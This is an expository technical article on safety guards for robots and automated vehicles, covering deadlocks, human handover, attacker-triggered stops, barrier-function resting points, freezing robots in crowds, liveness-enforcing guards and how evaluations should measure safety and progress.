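The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations has adopted common rules for automated driving (S&P Global, *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*). The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". SAE, an engineering standards body, commented on when the draft required manufacturers to report that a vehicle had failed to reach this condition (*ADS*, 2026). According to SAE, the draft did not require a report if the vehicle reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe place, and it did not define an unsafe place. Under such a rule, the stop just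 after the bend could count as a successful fallback.

### Handing over to a person

A person may have information that the guard lacks, for example that the object on the robot's left is an empty cardboard box. But the system still needs a safe default while it waits for a reply. If a driver takes ten seconds to respond, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in that time.

The system also needs a default, such as a safe stop, in case nobody responds. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the UN rules distinguish between systems that rely on a person to take over and systems that do not. The first kind must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If the person is unavailable or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

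The designer must also decide whether the person's commands go through the guard. If every rule applies to them, the system remains deadlocked after the handover, but if no rule applies, a tired operator can order a dangerous action that the guard would have stopped. One compromise is to let the person approve a low-confidence action but not override a hard block. In the three-move example, the operator could choose Forward or Right, but not Left. If hard blocks forbid every move, the operator needs some other authority, such as permission to switch off a faulty sensor after inspecting the robot.

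Frequent requests for help can overwhelm the people who answer them. If 50 robots each send two requests an hour and each request takes three minutes to handle, that is 300 minutes of work every hour. Five operators would be fully occupied, and requests that arrived together would still have to wait. The robots' safety then depends largely on what they do by default while waiting.

Silva's network-defence system includes an option called AskHuman, but the experiments don't show whether it helps. Over 30 episodes, the version with AskHuman had the same reported results as a version that tested the risk screen. Both had an average score of −7,901 and went over the restore budget in 10 per cent of episodes. With the default confidence threshold of 0, low confidence could not have triggered a request.

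### Stops that an attacker can trigger

An attacker who can predict what makes a system stop may be able to stop it on purpose. Suppose a delivery robot stops whenever an object is within a metre of its front, and waits until the object moves. Someone who leaves a heavy box in a narrow passage can keep the robot there indefinitely, preventing deliveries without making it break any safety rule. Security engineers call this kind of attack, which prevents a system from doing its job, a denial of service.

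How long such an attack lasts depends on how the robot returns to normal operation. If the robot resumes once the passage is clear, the attacker has to keep the passage blocked. If the program has terminated and a technician must restart it, one brief obstruction may stop the robot for hours. Limits on the number of actions create a similar weakness. In Silva's simulation, simple rule-based agents restored a machine after every alert about a malicious process. They averaged 115.9 restores and exceeded the limit of 50 in every episode. If a guard strictly enforced that limit, an attacker who could easily trigger 50 alerts could use up these agents' restores for the episode and then begin the real attack.

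An attacker can also target the people who supervise the system. If the 50 robots all stop at once and ask for help, five operators who need three minutes for each request take half an hour to answer them all. An urgent request could be near the end of the queue unless the system ranks requests by danger.

Designers can make forced stops less damaging without loosening any safety rule. The delivery robot could look for another route after a minute, return to its base if it finds none, and alert an operator if it stops repeatedly in the same place. Requiring two sensors to detect an obstacle before the robot stops would make false alarms harder to create, but the robot would then drive into a real obstacle that only one sensor could detect.

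## The trade-off between safety and progress

A robot can obey its safety rules by stopping, but then it makes no progress on its task. Relaxing the rules may let it finish, but it may also crash. How much safety or progress the designer must give up depends on the system's state.

### Why a deadlock forces a choice

In a deadlock, every available action breaks one of the guard's rules. The system can either act and break a rule, or do nothing and make no progress. A better method of choosing among the actions cannot avoid this trade-off.

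Sometimes not acting breaks the safety rule too. Suppose a drone has one minute of battery left and a limit of 0.1 on the risk of a collision. Landing in the busy street below carries a risk of 0.3, and flying to the nearest field carries a risk of 0.4. If the guard rejects both and sends no new command, the drone hovers for a minute and then falls into the street, which also breaks the limit.

In a deadlock, progress necessarily conflicts with the safety rule, but the rule may be stricter than safety requires. In the empty hall described earlier, every move violates the confidence threshold but harms nobody. A designer could loosen the threshold in that state without making the system less safe.

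A system that is not deadlocked can have both safety and progress if some sequence of permitted actions leads to its goal. Having a permitted action does not guarantee that such a sequence exists. For example, a robot in a dead end may be allowed to turn on the spot, but if a hard rule blocks the only exit, no controller can get it out without breaking that rule. If a permitted sequence exists and the system still never reaches its goal, the fault is in how it chooses its actions, which a designer may be able to correct.

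### Resting points in front of an obstacle

A guard based on a barrier function picks the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposes, which can stop a robot short of its target. Suppose the target is at (0, 0) on a map marked in metres, and the robot must stay out of a circle of radius 1 centred at (3, 0). The robot starts at (6, 0), with the circle between it and the target. Its policy always proposes moving straight towards the target, at a speed in metres per second equal to its distance from the target in metres.

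The guard slows the robot as it nears the circle, and the robot stops at (4, 0). There the policy proposes driving into the circle at 4 metres per second, but the guard permits only velocities that do not point inwards. The permitted velocity closest to the proposal is zero, so the robot stands still. It is not deadlocked, because the guard would still permit it to move sideways.

A robot at the edge of the circle but one millimetre off the line would escape. Its closest permitted velocity has a small sideways part, which grows as the robot moves, and the robot slides a metre along the edge in about 2.3 seconds. A point like (4, 0) is a saddle point, which attracts the robot from one direction and repels it in another. Small disturbances are usually enough to free a robot from such a point.

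A flat wall four metres wide, at right angles to the robot's path, creates a worse problem. The robot slides along the wall to the point nearest the target and stays there. If something pushes it sideways, it slides back. The round obstacle can also trap the robot if the policy corrects sideways errors seven times as fast as forward ones. A robot that meets the circle within 60 degrees of (4, 0) then slides to that point and stops.

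Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove where such resting points occur. They assume that the policy would always reach the target without the guard, that the target lies inside the safe set, and that some command always satisfies the barrier condition with room to spare. For a robot whose command sets its velocity directly, and a guard that measures ordinary distance between commands, a point $x^*$ away from the target is a resting point exactly when

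$$h(x^*) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad k(x^*) = \delta\, \nabla h(x^*) \ \text{ for some } \delta < 0.$$

Here $k$ is the policy's proposed velocity, and $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which the barrier function $h$ rises fastest, straight out of the obstacle. The robot therefore rests only at points on an obstacle's edge where the proposed velocity points straight into the obstacle. Changing the gain or choosing another valid barrier function for the same safe set does not change these resting points.

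For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues also find that a bounded obstacle creates an odd number of resting points, $2l-1$, of which $l$ are saddle points. Every such obstacle therefore creates at least one, though it may be one where robots rarely stay. The circle with the straight-line policy has one resting point, a saddle. The wall, if its corners are rounded, has three: the trap in the middle and a saddle near each end. With suitable settings, these systems never settle into a repeating cycle, so every run approaches either the target or a resting point.

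The analysis includes an obstacle for which every policy of the assumed kind leads to a stable resting point. Switching to another such policy would not help there, so the designer would need to add something, such as a planner that sets intermediate targets around the obstacle.

Several obstacles together can trap a robot that could get past any one of them alone. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) extends the condition to places where the edges of several unsafe regions meet. Suppose two forbidden circles of radius 1, centred at (3, 0.8) and (3, −0.8), overlap and form a notch at (3.6, 0). A robot that slides along either circle into the notch stops there because the other circle blocks it. Reis and colleagues call this a deadlock, although the robot could still back out.

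Some controllers can stop in open space. The program that Ames and colleagues describe adds slack to its goal condition, so the solver may accept slow progress, or none, to avoid a large command. Take a system that drifts away from its target at a speed equal to its distance $x$, so that $\dot x = x + u$. Suppose the goal condition requires $V = x^2/2$ to fall at a rate of at least $V$, and the solver minimizes $\tfrac12 u^2 + \tfrac12 p\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the slack. The system comes to rest at a distance of

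$$x = \sqrt{2/p}$$

from the target, which is 1.41 for $p = 1$ and 0.1 for $p = 200$. A higher price on slack brings the resting point closer without removing it. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, modify the program so that no unwanted resting points remain inside the safe set. Their change also removes one type of resting point at its edge, but others can remain.

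### The freezing robot

People moving around a robot can stop it even when a route exists. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named this the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. This is a standstill if the guard permits stopping, and a deadlock if it rejects every velocity, including zero. *Frozone* (2020), which steers a robot away from places where it is likely to freeze, warns that a frozen robot may halt or oscillate and can still end up in a collision.

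Trautman and Krause argue that planners get stuck in crowds mainly because they ignore how people make room for one another. Earlier researchers had focused on poor prediction. A planner that is unsure where each person will go has to keep clear of a wide area around everyone, and these areas soon fill the available space. Those researchers therefore tried to predict individuals more precisely or put an artificial limit on the uncertainty.

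Suppose three people walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor, with gaps of 40 centimetres between them, and the robot is 60 centimetres wide. A planner that perfectly predicted how they would walk if the robot were absent would find no gap wide enough. But two of them might each move 15 centimetres aside as the robot approaches, which would widen the gap between them to 70 centimetres. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise argues that even perfect knowledge of each person's path does not prevent freezing if the planner has no model of cooperation.

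Trautman and Krause built a statistical model that jointly predicts the movements of everyone in a crowd. On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, it performed about as well as the pedestrians or better. In another experiment, a planner that only reduced uncertainty was still highly overcautious.

A planner that expects people to make room is safe only if they do. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this by testing robots among simulated people who reacted to them and among recorded people who could not. In its method, a learned policy picks a point for the robot to follow, usually behind a group moving in a suitable direction, and a second controller plans the next ten steps towards that point while penalizing closeness to people. The paper compares this method with the second controller alone, heading straight for the goal; with ORCA, a rule-based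 planner in which each agent does its share of avoiding the others; and with two learned policies, CrowdAttn and SARL.

These results are from 500 test episodes using scenes from real pedestrian recordings. The last four columns are for people who did not react. When people reacted, no method had any collisions.

| Method | Arrived, people react | Arrived | Collided | Ran out of time | Time steps stopped |
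|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100% | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Second controller alone | 98% | 76% | 9% | 15% | 5.6% |
| CrowdAttn | 100% | 55% | 44% | 1% | 0.5% |
| ORCA | 77% | 61% | 26% | 13% | 4.4% |
| SARL | 78% | 24% | 71% | 5% | 1.4% |

Following the crowd almost eliminated stopping and removed the timeouts. It may have led to slightly more collisions than the second controller alone, though a difference of 3 percentage points in 500 episodes could be due to chance. CrowdAttn never collided with people who reacted to it but collided in 44 per cent of episodes with people who did not, which shows how much a robot can depend on other people's cooperation. The test with people who did not react is harsher than most real crowds, because recorded people walk into a robot that a real person would avoid.

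HiCrowd penalizes closeness instead of forbidding it, so its controller always has a command to send but does not guarantee that the robot keeps its distance. Zhu and colleagues saw no collisions or freezing in 20 trials in a busy museum. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A person walked with the robot and held a handle that let it move, which may have made visitors more likely to give way.

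*CoopUQ* (2026), which tested cooperative prediction in 48 real-world trials, reports that a robot surrounded by pedestrians may still hit a nearby wall. It suggests adjusting the robot's risk tolerance after a long stall, an idea similar to the iterative weakening of Jansen and colleagues.

### Rules that enforce progress

A designer can also write a rule against the standstill, as Katz did for the sending-rate controller Custard. After ten identical rounds, the rule blocks the repeated output once, and the system takes the network's next-best choice. If the network is still learning and the new rate works better, training should lead it to choose that rate again.

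The rule guarantees that the rate changes, but the network's second choice may be a lower rate, which would not reveal whether there is unused bandwidth. To force an increase, a designer could block every rate up to the current one, provided a higher rate exists. The count of identical rounds also restarts whenever a reading changes slightly, so ten in a row may seldom occur on a real connection. Grouping similar readings would solve this. Katz also suggests applying the rule only when network conditions are steady and good.

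An alternative is to block an output at random, with a low probability $q$ in each round. The probability that the rule has not acted after $n$ rounds is

$$(1-q)^n,$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The rule therefore acts eventually with probability 1. With $q = 0.001$, it takes 1,000 rounds on average, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it has not acted by then.

The random version needs no record of past rounds, and small changes in the readings cannot reset it, but it interrupts good decisions as often as bad ones and has no deadline. The ten-round version has one, so it enforces what Alpern and Schneider call a safety property, "never repeat the same round eleven times". Either version can cause a deadlock if other rules block the remaining outputs. Katz implemented the ten-round rule but reports no measurements of its effect on Custard's performance.

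### Guards for safety and liveness together

Some guards enforce both kinds of requirement from the start. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, describe one for ω-regular requirements, a broad class of conditions on infinite runs. An example is "never enter the loading bay, and return to the charger again and again". Before deployment, an algorithm works out three kinds of local condition from a map of the possible transitions:

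- Unsafe actions, which the system must never take.
- Actions that the system may take only a limited number of times, because repeating them forever would prevent it from meeting the requirement.
- Groups of actions that lead towards a goal. If the system keeps returning to the states where a group is available, it must keep taking some action from the group.

During operation, the guard changes the policy's probabilities. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and lowers that of a limited action each time the system takes it. It adds $\gamma c$ to the probability of each action in a goal group, where $c$ is the number of visits since the system last took an action from the group and $\gamma$ is a number the operator can change at any time. The guard then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold $\theta$,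 and rescales again.

Suppose a robot's policy turns towards the charger with probability 0.2 at a certain junction and continues working with probability 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.2$, after $c$ visits without charging, the probability of turning towards the charger is

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.2c}{1 + 0.2c}.$$

This gives 0.2 at first, 0.6 after five missed visits and 0.73 after ten. The chance of missing the charger five times in a row falls from 33 per cent without the guard to 7 per cent with it. With $\theta = 0.1$, the guard removes the option of working after 35 missed visits, so the robot has to turn, and the count then returns to zero.

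The proof that the system meets its requirement depends on several assumptions:

- The designer knows which states can follow each action, though not how probable they are.
- The system starts in the winning region, which here means the states from which it can meet the safety and liveness requirements together.
- The policy gives every action some probability. If it gave an unsafe action a probability of 1, the guard could leave every action at zero. Anand and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every action's probability to prevent this.

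Like a confidence threshold, $\theta$ must be low enough to leave at least one action, which here means below $1/n$ when $n$ actions remain. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a robot whose battery lasts an hour needs a larger $\gamma$ as the charge falls, or a separate safety rule about the battery.

Anand and colleagues tested the guard on 383 random grids in which a robot collected rewards in one area and had to keep visiting another. For a similar reward, the robot visited the required area much more often with their guard than with a method that made the policy more random. Raising $\gamma$ increased the visits further but reduced the reward, especially when the two areas were far apart. They could not compare their guard with the most similar ones because the software was not available. In a simulated moon landing, the lander already touched down safely without the guard, and the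 guard directed it to the landing pad. The published evidence for this consists of recordings without success rates.

### Fail-safe, nonmasking and masking responses

Research on fault-tolerant computing has terms for what a system preserves when something goes wrong. A fail-safe system keeps its safety properties but may stop making progress. A nonmasking system may break a safety property for a time but eventually returns to normal operation. A masking system keeps both safety and progress, so its users do not notice the fault. If the fault is that no action passes the guard, the responses compare as follows:

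| Response | Class | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | fail-safe | the system can reach a safe resting state in time |
| Loosening a threshold | nonmasking | the exception does no lasting harm, and the system returns to states where the original threshold permits an action |
| Predictive control barrier function | nonmasking | the model stays correct and the recovery starts close enough to the safe states |
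| Taking the safest action when every later state is also dangerous | none | |

No response can mask a deadlock if safety means obeying the guard's rules, because every action breaks at least one of them. Masking is possible if safety means avoiding collisions, as with the robot in the empty hall. A designer who claims that a response masks a deadlock therefore has to say which safety property it preserves.

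Nonmasking responses suit only harm that the system can undo.

Masking is easier to achieve before a deadlock occurs. If a broken motor makes an action unavailable, the guard of Anand and colleagues can treat that action as unsafe and recalculate its conditions. As long as the system is still in the winning region without that action, it can keep meeting every requirement.

### What an evaluation should count

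An evaluation needs to measure safety and progress separately, because a robot can do well on one by failing at the other. For example, CrowdAttn rarely stood still but often collided with people who did not react. A robot that never moved might never drive into anyone, but it would complete no task.

The evaluator should count how many times per hour the system has no permitted action left and record how long each deadlock lasts. A robot that deadlocks six times an hour for five seconds each time loses 30 seconds, while one that deadlocks once and waits 40 minutes for a technician loses far more time despite its lower count. The evaluator should also log whether a hard block or a threshold removed the last permitted action.

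Each time the guard loosens a rule to end a deadlock, the evaluator should record whether harm follows within a stated time. Three collisions after 200 such changes would be a rate of 1.5 per cent, but this rate alone does not show whether stopping would have been safer. In simulation, the evaluator can save the state at each deadlock and run it several times with each response, such as stopping or loosening the rule, to compare them in equally difficult situations.

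Zhu and colleagues measure time stopped, the share of time steps at which the robot's speed is zero. This measure doesn't count time when a robot oscillates or drives in circles, so the evaluator should also record periods in which the robot gets no closer to its goal, although some of these will be necessary detours.

The count of completed tasks needs a time limit. Zhu and colleagues allow three times as long as a direct trip would take. Tasks completed after a safety violation belong in a separate column, because otherwise a system that breaks the rules will look productive.

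All four measures depend on how difficult the environment is. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled crowd densities or test at densities beyond those used in development, which makes methods hard to compare. An evaluator can run the same system at several densities and guard settings, and plot violations against completed tasks for each. At a given density, the design that completes more tasks at the same violation rate has the better trade-off.
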